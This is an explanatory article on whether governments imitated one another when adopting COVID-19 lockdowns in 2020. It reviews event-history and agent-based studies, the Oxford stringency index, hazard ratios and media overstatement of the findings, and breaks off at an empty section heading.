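# Cross-National Imitation in the Spread of COVID-19 Lockdowns in 2020

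## What did governments do in spring 2020, and how is the spread of a policy studied?

In March 2020, most of the world's governments introduced strict measures against COVID-19, such as closing schools and banning public events, within about two weeks of one another. The disease had reached their countries at very different times, and some had not yet recorded a case. Such measures are called nonpharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) because they use no drug or vaccine. A lockdown is a nationwide package of NPIs that restricts movement and gathering. Political scientists and sociologists have since asked why the timing was so uniform. Governments may have imitated each other, adopting measures because others had, before anyone knew the results. They may also have reacted separately to a common shock, meaning news that reached them all at once.

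The outbreak came to light on 31 December 2019, when the health commission of the Chinese city of Wuhan reported a cluster of pneumonia cases. China locked the city down on 23 January 2020. *Timeline COVID-19*, by Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare, lists the lockdown alongside the first meeting of an emergency committee at the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, which ended without agreement. The committee met again on 30 January, and WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, the formal alarm under a binding agreement among its member states. WHO (2020) counted 7,818 confirmed cases worldwide that day, only 82 outside China. Shen and Vega's *Diffusion by Leadership* (2025) points out that few governments acted on the alarm at once.

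Italy became the next centre of the outbreak. Its government closed all schools in the first week of March and locked down the whole country a few days later. Soon after, on 11 March, WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic, a word with no legal consequence under the agreement. Four countries then accounted for 90% of cases and 81 countries reported none, according to the news timeline *From outbreak to pandemic*. Within five days 31 countries had closed their schools and 46 had cancelled public events. By Shen and Vega's count, governments closed more schools and workplaces and cancelled more events nationally in those five days than in the previous two and a half months. Researchers disagree about how much of that rush the declaration caused.

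### The size of the wave

Within 56 days of the first country closing its schools, 157 countries had done so, 140 of them within a month. Thirteen closed schools before their first recorded case. Of the five measures that Shen and Vega followed, workplace closures spread most slowly, but still reached 104 countries in 80 days.

Adoption was even more closely clustered among the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), then 36 mostly rich democracies. In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) found that almost 80% of these countries adopted the same four of five measures within two weeks. The five were school closures, workplace closures, cancelled public events, limits on internal movement and public information campaigns. Because information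 campaigns don't restrict activity, the 80% is not a count of lockdowns. They attribute much of the timing to the example of nearby countries.

Oswald, Suchak and Malleson (2023), in *An agent-based model of the 2020 international policy diffusion*, report that about 8% of countries had stringent lockdowns on 1 March and more than 90% by the end of the month. This most dramatic figure needs care, because they count a country as locked down if its schools were closed at the strictest level. They justify this by noting that the worldwide curves for the various measures correlate at above 0.9, meaning that when one measure became more common, so did the others. This is weaker support than it seems, since any two curves that climb steeply in the same month will correlate strongly, whether or not the same countries took both measures. The 90% is believable as a figure for school closures, and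 it fits the count of 157 countries reasonably well.

*A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies* (Hale, Angrist and colleagues, 2021) compared 183 countries and found that most moved to a high level of response in the same two weeks of mid-March, regardless of the local course of the disease. Most of these countries did so before their tenth death, and many before their tenth recorded case. Hale and colleagues cautiously suggest that governments may have watched their neighbours or the world as a whole.

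Two years later, Hale, Petherick and colleagues (2023) wrote more firmly of a "copycat effect" in *Variation in government responses to COVID-19*. They add that Europe and East Asia, which the virus hit early, often took longer than other regions to impose strict measures, counting from each country's hundredth case. This may not justify the firmer wording. A worldwide alarm in mid-March would have produced the same pattern without any copying, because it would have reached the countries hit later at an earlier stage of their epidemics.

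### How the Oxford tracker turns decisions into numbers

Most of these figures are based on one database, the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker. Shen and Vega took their school-closure dates from UNESCO, the UN's education agency, and used the tracker for the rest. The finished database covers 185 countries for every day from 1 January 2020 to 31 December 2022. More than 1,500 volunteers read government websites and news reports and scored each government's response on 25 indicators.

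Most indicators use an ordinal scale, on which a higher number means a stricter measure but the steps need not be equal in size. For schools, 0 means open as normal, 1 means open with significant precautions or a recommendation to close, 2 means closed at some levels of education, and 3 means closed at all levels. A separate flag shows whether the measure was general, covering the whole country, or targeted at part of it. To combine indicators, Hale and colleagues convert each one to a score between 0 and 100. For an indicator with a geographic flag the formula is

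score = 100 × (v − 0.5 × (1 − f)) / N

where v is the recorded level, N is the top of the scale, and f is 1 for a general measure and 0 for a targeted one. If there is no measure, the score is 0. The stringency index is the plain average of nine such scores, eight for closures and restrictions on movement and one for public information campaigns.

The stringency index barely distinguishes a national school closure from a regional one. A country that closes every school scores 100 × 3/3 = 100 on the school-closure indicator, while a country that closes every school in a single province scores 100 × 2.5/3, or about 83. Because the index averages nine indicator scores, this difference changes it by less than two points. When a country has a weak national rule and a strict regional one, the volunteers record the strict one. This suits research on local outbreaks but overstates what the country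 as a whole was doing, most of all in large federal countries.

The scores also leave out enforcement and compliance. In spring 2020 French residents had to fill in a form before leaving home and British residents did not, yet both countries got the same score for their stay-at-home orders. The dating of measures may matter more for the study of imitation, because volunteers entered a measure from the day it took effect rather than the day the government announced it. If a government decided on Thursday to close schools from Monday, the closure appears in the data after anything its neighbours did over the weekend, and an independent decision can look like a response to them.

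Researchers also set their own rules for what counts as adoption. Sebhatu and colleagues used an early version of the tracker with a shorter scale and counted only nationwide requirements. Shen and Vega left out decisions by regional governments. Oswald and colleagues used the tracker's national score, which can reach its maximum because of a policy in a single region. A country can therefore count as an adopter in one study but not in another.

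### Policy diffusion and the S-shaped curve

Policy diffusion is the process in which one government's choice of a policy changes the chance that others adopt it. When governments adopt the same policy at about the same time, it counts as diffusion only if earlier choices abroad affected later ones. A government may learn from others, adopting a measure because it had good results elsewhere. It may compete with them, as when countries cut taxes to attract the same investors. A powerful lender may force it to adopt a policy, or it may imitate other governments.

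The number of governments that have adopted a policy usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. A few governments adopt it first, then many follow in a short period, and the curve flattens when few are left. Shen and Vega found this shape for all five of their measures. The curve can also level off well below 100%. Declarations of a state of emergency in early 2020 levelled off at about half of all countries, according to research that Oswald and colleagues review.

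Imitation can produce an S-shaped curve. If holdouts become more likely to adopt as they see more adopters, the number of new adoptions on a given day is roughly proportional to adopters multiplied by holdouts. In a world of 100 countries, that product is 5 × 95 = 475 near the start, 50 × 50 = 2,500 at the midpoint, and 475 again near the end. But governments that ignore each other can also produce an S. If each adopts when the death toll reaches its own threshold, and most thresholds are near the middle of the range, the count of adopters will also climb slowly, then fast, then slowly. Theorists also disagree about whether imitation produces an S at all. Ring concluded from a 2014 model, which Oswald and colleagues also discuss, that learning and competition produce an S while imitation produces a rather flat curve.

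### The event-history model

Researchers can conclude little from the shape of the curve, so they look at which countries acted sooner. An event-history model is a statistical model of how long each country waits before adopting a measure and what shortens or lengthens the wait. Its central quantity is the hazard, the rate at which countries that have not yet adopted the measure do so at a given moment. With daily data, the hazard is roughly the chance that a country that has not adopted the measure by the start of a day adopts it that day.

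In an invented example, schools are still open in Northland, Midland and Southland. Three of Northland's neighbours have closed their schools, one of Midland's has, and none of Southland's have. A country has a 4% chance of closing its schools on any day if no neighbour has done so, and each neighbour that has multiplies the chance by 1.5. The daily chance is then 4% for Southland, 6% for Midland and 4% × 1.5³, or 13.5%, for Northland. If nothing else changed, Southland would close its schools after 25 days on average and Northland after a little over seven. The 1.5 is the hazard ratio, the factor by which a one-unit increase in a variable multiplies the rate of adoption. A ratio below 1 would mean slower adoption.

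With real data the researcher works backwards, from the adoptions to the ratio. Suppose Northland closes its schools next. If neighbours made no difference, the chance that it would be Northland rather than one of the other two was one in three. With a hazard ratio of 1.5 the chance was 13.5 / (13.5 + 6 + 4), or 57%, so the higher ratio makes the outcome less surprising. The Cox model, the version that both Sebhatu and colleagues and Shen and Vega use, repeats this comparison at every adoption in the data and finds the ratio that fits the whole sequence best. In symbols,

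h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

where h₀(t) is the baseline rate (the 4%), x is the variable of interest (here the number of closed neighbours) and exp(β) is the hazard ratio. The baseline cancels out of each comparison, so nobody has to know how it rose and fell over time. Some studies report β itself, in which case anything above zero means faster adoption. Countries that never adopt still count, because they waited at least until the data end.

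Researchers choose what t measures, and for lockdowns the choice matters a great deal. Sebhatu and colleagues count t from each country's first reported case, so they compare countries that are equally far into their own epidemics but on different calendar dates. If the virus reached a country late, then by its twentieth day more of its neighbours have closed their schools and the news everywhere is worse. Unless the researcher accounts for the date separately, the hazard ratio for neighbours can reflect both the neighbours' closures and the worsening news.

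Shen and Vega instead measure time from the tenth case in a country's region. This lets them include governments that acted before their own country's first case, which are among the most interesting for studying imitation.

### Slower diffusions

The closures of 2020 spread far faster than the policies this literature usually studies. Shen and Vega collect earlier cases for comparison, as do Oswald and colleagues.

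| Policy | Where it spread | Time taken | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| School closures, 2020 | 157 countries | 56 days | Shen and Vega |
| Hospital financing reform | OECD countries | 18 years | Shen and Vega |
| Flat taxes | Postcommunist countries | 21 years | Shen and Vega |
| More independent central banks | 84 countries | 18 years (1990–2008) | Oswald and colleagues |
| Soil, air and water protection laws | OECD, Central and Eastern Europe | Four to five decades | Oswald and colleagues |

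Influence between governments does not explain all of the gap. A hospital financing reform takes long preparation, while a government can close schools by decree. Shen and Vega chose their five measures partly because governments could put them into force almost immediately and without special expertise. Delay also does more harm in an epidemic than in the reform of an outdated tax code.

Lockdowns spread so quickly that governments had little time to learn from one another, since learning requires waiting for results abroad. In March 2020 the only results available were China's. On 28 February, five weeks after Wuhan's lockdown began, a joint mission of WHO and China published a report praising the Chinese lockdowns. A government could therefore reasonably say that it had learned from China, but it could hardly have learned from its neighbours, whose closures were often only days old.

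## Did OECD governments follow their neighbours or their own epidemics?

In August 2020, Sebhatu and colleagues reported in PNAS that governments in the 36 OECD countries adopted a measure sooner when more countries in their region had already done so, and that a country's own COVID-19 deaths did not predict the timing. News sites soon turned this into the claim that governments had copied each other without looking at their own epidemics. The link with earlier adopters in the region is fairly solid, at least as a correlation. The claim about governments' own epidemics is much weaker, largely because reported deaths are a poor measure of what governments feared in March 2020.

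### How the study compared countries

The study runs from 15 January to 30 March 2020 and covers five measures, from school closures to public information campaigns. Sebhatu and colleagues left out public transport closures because only nine OECD countries imposed them nationwide, and they say that including them makes no difference to the main results. The 36 countries could have made 180 adoptions, but the data contain 138. Some governments had not adopted a measure by the end of March. The data also exclude measures adopted before a country's first confirmed case, because the analysis counts time from that case. Those early adoptions would have been useful evidence, since a government that acts with no cases at home is responding to something other than a local outbreak.

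The researchers chose the OECD because its members have similar economies, health systems and political institutions, so a school closure places roughly the same burden on each. They argue that this similarity should make it harder to find any explanation for the timing other than epidemiology. Evidence that governments were influenced by their neighbours would therefore be more telling in the OECD than in a more varied group.

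The central variable is adoption density, the number of countries in the same region that have already adopted the measure. Sebhatu and colleagues point out that a worldwide count of earlier adopters would be hard to interpret, because countries that face the same problem and act at about the same time produce the same pattern as countries that copy. A regional count differs between regions on the same day. The researchers also expected nearby countries to matter more, because a government can more easily see what is happening there and its critics will compare it with those countries.

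To separate the influence of neighbours from each country's own circumstances, the model includes deaths per 100,000 people, hospital beds, population density, the share of people over 65, the share living in cities, income per head, tax revenue and income inequality. It also includes a score for electoral democracy, from 0 to 100, which the V-Dem project in Gothenburg compiles from surveys of country experts. These scores vary little in the data, with an average of 83 and a standard deviation of 9.

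Each country can contribute up to five adoptions, and these are not independent because a prime minister may close schools, ban events and send office workers home in one speech. Sebhatu and colleagues account for this by clustering adoptions by country when they calculate the margins of error. For most purposes, though, the study's sample size is still closer to its 36 countries than to its 138 adoptions.

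### What the main model found

The table gives the most important hazard ratios from the model that includes all of these variables. Sebhatu and colleagues report the confidence intervals for the top two rows, and the others were calculated from their standard errors.

| Variable | One unit | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption density | One more country in the region | 1.320 | 1.133 to 1.538 |
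| Electoral democracy | One point out of 100 | 0.939 | 0.881 to 0.999 |
| Population density | About 2.7 times as dense | 2.006 | 1.48 to 2.72 |
| Hospital beds | One more per 1,000 people | 0.701 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| Income inequality | One point out of 100 | 0.807 | 0.70 to 0.92 |
| COVID-19 deaths | One more per 100,000 people | 0.097 | 0.007 to 1.40 |

Suppose that two countries are both 15 days past their first case and alike in everything else the model includes, but schools have closed in two countries in the first one's region and in five in the second's. Each of the three extra closures multiplies the second country's rate of adoption by 1.32, which makes it about 2.3 times the first country's. The interval for this factor runs from about 1.5 to 3.6, so the effect is clear but its size is uncertain.

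In a plain-language summary, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues write that countries with more electoral democracy were 6% slower, which is the effect of a single point on a 100-point scale. Over ten points, roughly one standard deviation, the adoption rate falls to 0.939¹⁰, or 53% of what it would otherwise be. This result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the interval over ten points runs from 28% to 99%, so the difference could be very large or almost nothing.

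Sebhatu and colleagues call population density by far the strongest predictor, but that ranking depends on the unit of measurement, because the model uses the logarithm of density. A country has to be 2.7 times as dense to double its rate of adoption, and two or three more adopters in its region would have about the same effect. One extra hospital bed per 1,000 people goes with a 30% lower rate, as one would expect if governments considered their own needs, since a country with more beds can wait longer.

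The estimate for deaths is too imprecise to take literally. It implies that one more death per 100,000 people cuts the rate of adoption by 90%, the opposite of what one would expect. The interval runs from a reduction of more than 99% to an increase of 40%, and the p-value is between 0.05 and 0.10. A simpler version of the model gave a ratio of 0.331, or a reduction of about 67%, also with a very large margin of error.

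Part of the problem is the size of the unit. In a country of ten million people, one death per 100,000 means 100 deaths, but Hale and colleagues found that most governments worldwide had moved to a high level of response before their tenth death. Ten deaths in such a country would be a tenth of a unit, for which the ratio is 0.097 to the power of 0.1, or about 0.79, with an interval of 0.61 to 1.03. So at the death tolls most governments had seen when they decided, the model is compatible with a moderate slowing or with no effect.

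The estimate might also come out below 1 because deaths accumulate while a government hesitates. By late March, the countries that had many deaths and had still not adopted a measure were, almost by definition, the reluctant ones. Comparing them with countries that had few deaths and acted early makes deaths look like a cause of delay, when the delay may have caused the deaths.

### Why stronger democracies started later and then followed more closely

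Sebhatu and colleagues expected democracies to be slower to act, although they acknowledge that one could argue the opposite. Elected leaders need public approval, which might push them to act fast, and a free press helps them stay informed. But closing schools and confining people restricts rights that democracies protect. Opposition parties, courts and ombudsmen have a say, the media debate the alternatives, and a leader who misjudges the public mood can lose office.

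They did not expect the other half of their result. When they let the effect of neighbours vary with the level of democracy, the stronger democracies turned out to be more responsive to what others in the region had done. In this version of the model the hazard ratio for one more adopter is

0.471 × 1.013^D

where D is the country's democracy score. The 0.471 on its own is the ratio for a country that scores zero, and there is no such country in the OECD. At a score of 70 the formula gives about 1.16, so one more adopter in the region raises the rate by 16%. At 90 it gives about 1.51. These figures rest on rounded coefficients. If the 1.013 is really anything between 1.0125 and 1.0135, the first could be anywhere from 1.12 to 1.20 and the second from 1.44 to 1.57. The gap between the two survives the rounding, though the statistical uncertainty in both coefficients is larger than that.

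In the same model, stronger democracies adopted the measure more slowly, but the gap narrowed as other countries in their region acted. If no country in the region has adopted the measure, a country that scores ten points higher than another on democracy adopts it at about 28% of the other's rate. With five earlier adopters in the region, this rises to about 54%. The gap would disappear with about ten, and only Northern Europe had that many OECD members.

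A political explanation is plausible. A government that must persuade parliament, the courts and voters has a hard time when it is the only one proposing to close schools. Once several nearby countries have closed theirs, it can cite them to justify doing the same, and its opponents can cite them to criticise it if it does nothing. Karl Wennberg, a co-author of the study, told the British online magazine spiked that a politician who follows everyone else and suffers as they do can say that little could have been done. A less accountable government doesn't need other countries' example to justify its decision or excuse a bad outcome.

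The pattern could also result from timing, since the first governments to act had nobody to follow. If the less democratic governments closed schools early, they did so when few neighbours had, so the data contain little evidence of how they would have reacted to many earlier adopters. Geography may also contribute. Hungary, Poland, Turkey and Mexico are not in the same regions as the established democracies of Western and Northern Europe, so a difference between regions could be mistaken for a difference between political systems. When Sebhatu and colleagues limited the most extreme democracy scores, such as those of Hungary and Turkey, their main results became more pronounced. This makes it less likely that one or two unusual countries explain the slower start, but it does not rule out a difference between regions.

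The slower start among more democratic countries does not hold worldwide either. Cronert, in *Democracy, State Capacity, and COVID-19 Related School Closures*, examined 134 countries and found that democracies tended to close schools more quickly than other countries. The two results do not have to conflict, because Cronert compared democracies with dictatorships, while nearly all OECD members are democracies of some kind. He also measured from the tenth confirmed case instead of the first. But it would be unwise to generalise from the OECD result, which concerns differences among mostly democratic countries and is barely significant even there.

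### Separate measures and other checks

Sebhatu and colleagues ran the model separately for each of the five measures, because pooling them could hide the fact that neighbours mattered for only one or two. For every measure, countries adopted faster when more of their region had already done so. Stronger democracies were slower only to close schools and workplaces, the two measures that disrupt daily life most. They were apparently no slower to cancel public events such as football matches and concerts.

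These separate models use little data. There were 138 adoptions across the five measures, or about 28 each, and the main model has ten variables. Statisticians often want about ten events per variable, which the pooled model has and the separate ones do not. The margins of error for deaths and population density were so large that Sebhatu and colleagues left both out of their chart. The separate results are useful for checking that the effects have the same direction for each measure, but not for estimating their size.

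Most of the other checks concern the definitions. The main model counts only compulsory, nationwide measures. When Sebhatu and colleagues also counted recommendations, the results were nearly identical. When they counted only recommendations, the effects were smaller but still significant. This is consistent with governments looking to others mainly for decisions with serious consequences, but recommendations are also harder to predict because governments can easily issue them at any time.

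The researchers also replaced the regional count with a count of earlier adopters in the whole OECD. The results were again similar but weaker, as they had predicted, which supports some regional influence. It does not show that governments copied each other, because outbreaks are regional too. If the virus was spreading through Southern Europe, several governments there would have had reason to close schools in the same week. A regional count would then predict their timing better than an OECD-wide one, even if each government had ignored what the others were doing.

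Sebhatu and colleagues also tested a term for the days after the pandemic declaration of 11 March. Adding it left the main results unchanged, but they dropped it from the main analysis because it overlapped so much with the counts of earlier adopters. Both rise as March goes on, so they are hard to separate in a model that counts days from each country's first case.

The check most relevant to local epidemics replaces deaths with confirmed cases, and the estimates for neighbours and for democracy held up. They also held up when the model recorded only whether a country had reached ten confirmed cases, and when it allowed for differences in the quality of national statistics. An attempt to test whether experience with SARS in 2003 made countries act faster was inconclusive, because Canada was the only OECD member that had had more than 100 SARS cases.

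### Did governments ignore their own epidemics?

The strong reading of the study is that governments followed their neighbours more than their own epidemics. In a press release from Linköping University (2020), where two of the authors worked, Wennberg says the decisions had no correlation, or a very weak one, with standard indicators such as cases, deaths and intensive-care capacity. He says the number of neighbouring countries that had already acted was more important.

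The model does not support this claim about hospitals. It uses hospital beds rather than intensive-care places, and countries with more beds waited longer to act, a statistically significant result. Densely populated countries, where the virus would be expected to spread more easily, acted sooner. Both variables reflect a country's own vulnerability, though not the state of its epidemic on a given day, and governments acted as if they had taken them into account.

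The model's baseline rate also absorbs much of the response to the local epidemic. The model compares only countries that are equally far from their first case, so a general tendency to close schools as an outbreak grew older would not show up in the estimate for any variable. The estimate for deaths shows only whether, among countries that were, for instance, twenty days past their first case, those with more deaths acted sooner. It could show no effect even if governments followed their own epidemics closely.

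Deaths are a bad guide to the size of an epidemic because they lag so far behind infections. Suppose that one infected person in a hundred dies, 20 days after catching the virus, and that infections double every four days. About 100 people will have caught the virus by the time the first person to die catches it. Infections then double five times before that person dies, so a government that has counted one death would have about 3,200 infections. A country with no deaths might have had no outbreak at all, or a large one that was two weeks old.

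Confirmed cases appear sooner than deaths, which makes them the better test, but in early March many countries tested mainly travellers and people who were seriously ill, so a low count could mean few infections or few tests. Sebhatu and colleagues defend the use of cases, arguing that officials had no other figures when they made their decisions. This is fair as far as the figures go, but officials also had hospital reports and forecasts from their own scientists, and they knew how few people they were testing. The model includes none of this. The check with confirmed cases shows that the estimate for neighbours does not depend on using deaths, but it does not show that governments ignored cases.

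Governments close schools to prevent deaths, so one that understood how fast the virus spread would act while its death count was at or near zero. A later analysis would then find no link between deaths and timing. Sebhatu and colleagues themselves suggest that the measures may have been preventive rather than a reaction to a national outbreak. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments ignored their own situation. If anything, a strong positive effect of deaths would have been more worrying, because it would suggest that governments had waited too long to act.

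Governments may have learned about the danger at home from their neighbours' closures. If a country with a similar population and many travellers in common closes its schools, it may have found an outbreak that is about to reach its neighbours or has already spread there undetected. Sebhatu and colleagues suggest in their summary that a government may follow others because they might know something it does not. The main model includes each country's own deaths but not those of the countries around it, so some of the effect it attributes to neighbours' decisions may come from neighbours' outbreaks.

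The study's regions are too coarse to show whether governments followed their neighbours or their own epidemics. The study uses the United Nations' classification, with four regions for Europe, one for Asia and the Pacific and one for the Americas. Austria, France and Switzerland all border Italy, but they are in Western Europe and Italy is in Southern Europe, so Italy's school closure in the first week of March adds nothing to their count of earlier adopters. Chile, however, is in the same region as Canada. If governments did watch the countries next door, a measure this crude probably understates how much that mattered. The coarse regions also mean that a high count may indicate little more than that a country is in a part of the world where the virus was already spreading.

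Sebhatu and colleagues also make an argument for imitation that does not depend on the model. On 16 March researchers at Imperial College London published a widely read simulation of different measures. They favoured distancing by the whole population, isolating cases and closing schools and universities, and found that banning mass gatherings would do relatively little. Yet bans on public events were among the measures OECD governments adopted most widely. This suggests that governments did not choose measures by carefully ranking their effectiveness. The evidence is only suggestive, however, because many of the bans came before the simulation, and cancelling events is less disruptive than closing schools, so a government unsure of the benefits might reasonably start there.

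The finding about neighbours still holds, but the finding about local epidemics is in doubt. Two OECD countries at the same stage of their recorded epidemics, with similar hospitals and populations, tended to act at different speeds if different numbers of countries in their regions had acted before them. Reported deaths cannot show how much each country also responded to its own outbreak.

### How the finding reached the public

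Sebhatu and colleagues are more cautious in the body of their PNAS article than in its abstract. In the discussion, they refer to what "appears to be" international mimicry. They allow that a threat common to all countries may be part of the explanation, but no more than part. They also write that they cannot judge the best time for any country to act, only that some may have acted sooner than they needed to. In the abstract, they state without qualification that governments in a severe crisis take their cue from the decisions of other countries.

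Linköping University's press release was less cautious still. According to the release, politicians in more democratic countries were more likely to decide as their neighbours did "without further analysis". It defines diffusion as the spread of policies without analysis, but researchers also use the term for governments that study results abroad and learn from them. The study's data consist of dates, case counts and national statistics, with no record of what ministers read or discussed before they decided, so they cannot show that analysis was missing.

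A month later, the Dutch news site Duurzaamnieuws reported the same idea under the headline *Governments copycat, not analyse, corona measures* (2020). The introduction to spiked's *How the West followed China into lockdown* goes further, saying that four in five developed countries locked down within a fortnight because they "simply copied" one another. "Lockdown" is a loose term here, because the figure refers to four measures that a government could impose without ordering people to stay at home. Sebhatu and colleagues list these as cancelled events, closed schools, closed workplaces and limits on internal movement. The claim about copying is less accurate still. In the model, a country was about 2.3 times as likely to act on a given day when three more countries in its region had already done so, which does not mean that it acted for that reason alone.

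Wennberg's own comments to spiked were more measured than the magazine's version. He said there is some value in looking at what one's neighbours do, and that the problem is doing it blindly. But he also said that epidemiological factors did not explain governments' reactions, so the magazine's version had some basis.

Sebhatu and colleagues do not claim to know whether governments learned from each other, emulated each other or gave in to pressure. They suggest that future researchers collect data on the networks between governments to find out.

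## Which countries did governments copy, and did they also copy the lifting of restrictions?

In 2020 governments' restrictions moved more closely with those of neighbouring countries than with those of countries that shared their language, traded with them or had a similar political system. Among OECD countries, tightening spread from neighbour to neighbour, but there was no sign that loosening did. Several teams have found that neighbours mattered, with fairly consistent results. The evidence for a difference between tightening and loosening comes from a single study, and copying may not fully explain that difference.

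### Neighbours, political peers and shared languages

*Contagious COVID-19 policies* (Mistur, Givens and Matisoff, 2023) tracked daily changes in social distancing rules around the world in 2020 and concluded that governments imitated their geographic neighbours, countries with a similar level of democracy, and countries with a related language. A companion study, *The Sincerest Form of Flattery* (Givens and Mistur, 2020), asked whether nationalist governments also imitated one another, and estimated the influence of each kind of peer.

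The companion study covers 196 countries from 1 January to 13 July 2020. Givens and Mistur predicted a country's stringency index from its peers' average stringency the day before, its own confirmed cases and national characteristics. The table shows the results with all five kinds of peer in the same model.

| Peers | What makes two countries peers | Coefficient | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
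| Neighbours | A shared border, or less than 400 miles of water between them | 0.590 | 9.0 |
| Nationalist governments | Similar expert ratings of how far the government uses nationalism to justify its rule | 0.066 | 5.0 |
| Political peers | Similar scores for electoral democracy | 0.003 | 1.0 |
| Language peers | Closely related languages | 0.020 | 0.7 |
| Trading partners | Large imports from one to the other | About 0 | −0.5 |

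Only the estimates for neighbours and nationalist governments are more than two standard errors from zero, which chance alone seldom produces, so the other three results are unclear. The coefficients can't be compared directly, because Givens and Mistur weight each average differently and the political one can run into the thousands. The estimate for neighbours means that, on the index's 100-point scale, a country scored about 5.9 points higher when its neighbours' average had been 10 points higher the day before.

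The weak results for political and language peers conflict with the findings of Mistur and colleagues. The difference may come from the sample. The full model covers only 77 of the 196 countries, and Givens and Mistur calculated nationalist similarity only among countries with above-average nationalism. Political similarity could still matter among the other countries. Geographic neighbours are the only peers with a clear effect in both studies.

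The result for nationalist governments is less certain than it appears in the table. It did not hold in one check, which combined a different measure of nationalist similarity with the overall index. The method also can't show which of two similar governments moved first, and Givens and Mistur warn that methods of this kind can exaggerate imitation. They point out that nationalist leaders were in contact and praised each other. In March President Trump left Britain out of his ban on travel from Europe and complimented its government, although Britain had more cases than many of the countries he included. This is evidence of sympathy between the two governments, but it doesn't show that either copied the other's restrictions.

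Both studies use fixed effects, which remove the influence of anything about a country that stayed the same throughout the period, such as its constitution or its hospitals. In effect, the model compares each country only with itself on other days. Suppose Northland's index averages 40 over the period and Southland's 60. The model subtracts these averages, so Southland's generally stricter policy no longer affects the results.

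Fixed effects for countries don't remove the effect of events that hit every country on the same day. If Northland's and Southland's scores both go from 10 to 80 in the week after WHO's pandemic declaration, Northland moves from 30 points below its average to 40 above, and Southland from 50 below to 20 above. Each country's score then predicts the other's, even if neither government paid attention to the other. Researchers can deal with this by adding a fixed effect for each day, which subtracts the worldwide average for that date. Givens and Mistur include fixed effects only for countries, and they acknowledge that changing advice from health officials could bias their results.

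Some of the estimate for neighbours may therefore come from the worldwide rise in restrictions in March. That rise does not explain why neighbours' restrictions predict a country's own so much better than those of its political or language peers, which increased in the same weeks. Regional outbreaks might explain the difference. Sebhatu and colleagues left confirmed cases in neighbouring countries out of their main model, but Givens and Mistur included them, and the estimate for neighbours' restrictions remained strong. This is useful evidence that governments responded to more than their neighbours' published case counts, although those counts missed many infections.

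Givens and Mistur go further and conclude that countries imitated their neighbours instead of responding to health statistics, but their model is a poor basis for this conclusion. It lets the effect of a country's own cases depend on its income, hospital beds, share of people over 65 and several other characteristics. The coefficient for cases alone is therefore the estimated effect in a country that scores zero on all of them, with no hospital beds and nobody over 65. Its lack of statistical significance doesn't show how real governments responded.

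### States of emergency

A government that declares a state of emergency gains powers it does not normally have. Lundgren, Klamberg and colleagues (2020), in *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19*, examined these declarations in 180 countries between 1 January and 12 June 2020. Governments were more likely to declare an emergency when others in their region had done so. Lundgren and colleagues suggest that when many governments declared emergencies at the same time, doing so did less damage to a government's reputation, and this made it an option for a wider range of governments. The likelihood of a declaration also depended on a country's democratic institutions and its preparedness for a pandemic.

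In a press release on the German science news service idw, Lundgren says governments declared about as many emergencies in the first half of 2020 as from 2010 to 2019. Latin America, Southern Europe and parts of Africa had a particularly large share.

Emergency declarations are in one way better evidence of imitation than school closures, because only about half of all countries made one. News that reached every government at once cannot by itself explain why declarations were common in some regions and rare in others. But countries in the same region often have similar constitutions, which determine whether a government needs emergency powers to close shops or confine people to their homes. A cluster of declarations in Latin America could reflect a shared legal tradition as well as imitation.

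*Pandemic states of emergency*, a review by International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, found that the strongest democracies and the authoritarian regimes were less likely to declare an emergency than the countries in between. The number of countries declaring one peaked in the first wave, even though later waves were much larger. If governments had declared emergencies mainly in proportion to their caseloads, the peak should have come later.

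### A simulation without case numbers

Oswald and colleagues took the idea of imitation further by simulating March 2020 without any information about the epidemic. The actors in their agent-based model are 164 countries that each follow simple rules. Each country is either locked down or not, and a full school closure counts as a lockdown. The simulation starts from the real situation on 1 March and advances one day at a time.

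Every country that is still open looks at the 18 countries most similar to it among those already locked down. The distance between two countries is

d = (income gap + democracy gap + distance between capitals) / 3

where each part runs from 0 to 1, and 1 is the largest gap between any two countries. If the average distance to the 18 falls below the country's own threshold, it locks down. Suppose that the average gaps are 0.05 for income, 0.10 for democracy and 0.30 for location. The distance is then 0.15, and a country with a threshold of 0.13 stays open. If more countries like it lock down the next day and bring the average to 0.12, it follows them.

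In the simulation, a country can also lock down without copying others, usually with a chance of about 1% a day. This chance is higher in densely populated countries and lower in democracies, though democracies copy more readily. Oswald and colleagues based both assumptions on the findings of Sebhatu and colleagues, so the simulation is not independent evidence for them.

The average of 100 simulation runs followed the real number of lockdowns almost exactly, with a correlation above 0.99. This match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because Oswald and colleagues had adjusted the settings until the simulated curve resembled the real one. They chose a peer group of 18 because it gave the most plausible curve, so the number is not a measurement of how many countries a government watches.

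The simulation was much worse at predicting which countries would lock down. In mid-March it classified only about half of them correctly, no better than tossing a coin for each country. Oswald and colleagues then compared 1,000 runs with the real data every five days, dropped those that fitted badly and duplicated those that fitted well. This reduced the error in the total number of lockdowns by up to three quarters but hardly improved the predictions for individual countries. No run got much more than 60% of them right between 10 and 20 March. If governments followed similar countries, information about similarity should have been most useful on those days. The measure of similarity may explain this, since it leaves out trade and air travel, as Oswald and colleagues acknowledge.

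Simulations without any copying could fit the S-shaped curve equally well, because governments that ignore each other can also produce one. If each of the 164 governments reacted to WHO's announcement after its own delay, the correlation would probably also be close to 1 after some adjustment to the data. Oswald and colleagues did not run such a model, so their fit shows only that imitation could have produced the wave.

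Leaving out case numbers does not settle the question either, because the virus often reached similar, nearby countries at about the same time, so each could have been reacting to its own outbreak. Governments may also have been following their own plans. *The value conflict between freedom and security*, a comparison of democracies and autocracies, points out that national pandemic plans included school closures but not border closures. Similar school closures are therefore weak evidence of diffusion, and the simulation covers no other measure.

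In some of the individual runs, too few countries acted on their own initiative in early March to set off mass adoption by 20 March. If imitation drove the wave of lockdowns in 2020, that wave may have depended on a small number of early ones.

### Domestic politics after the first wave

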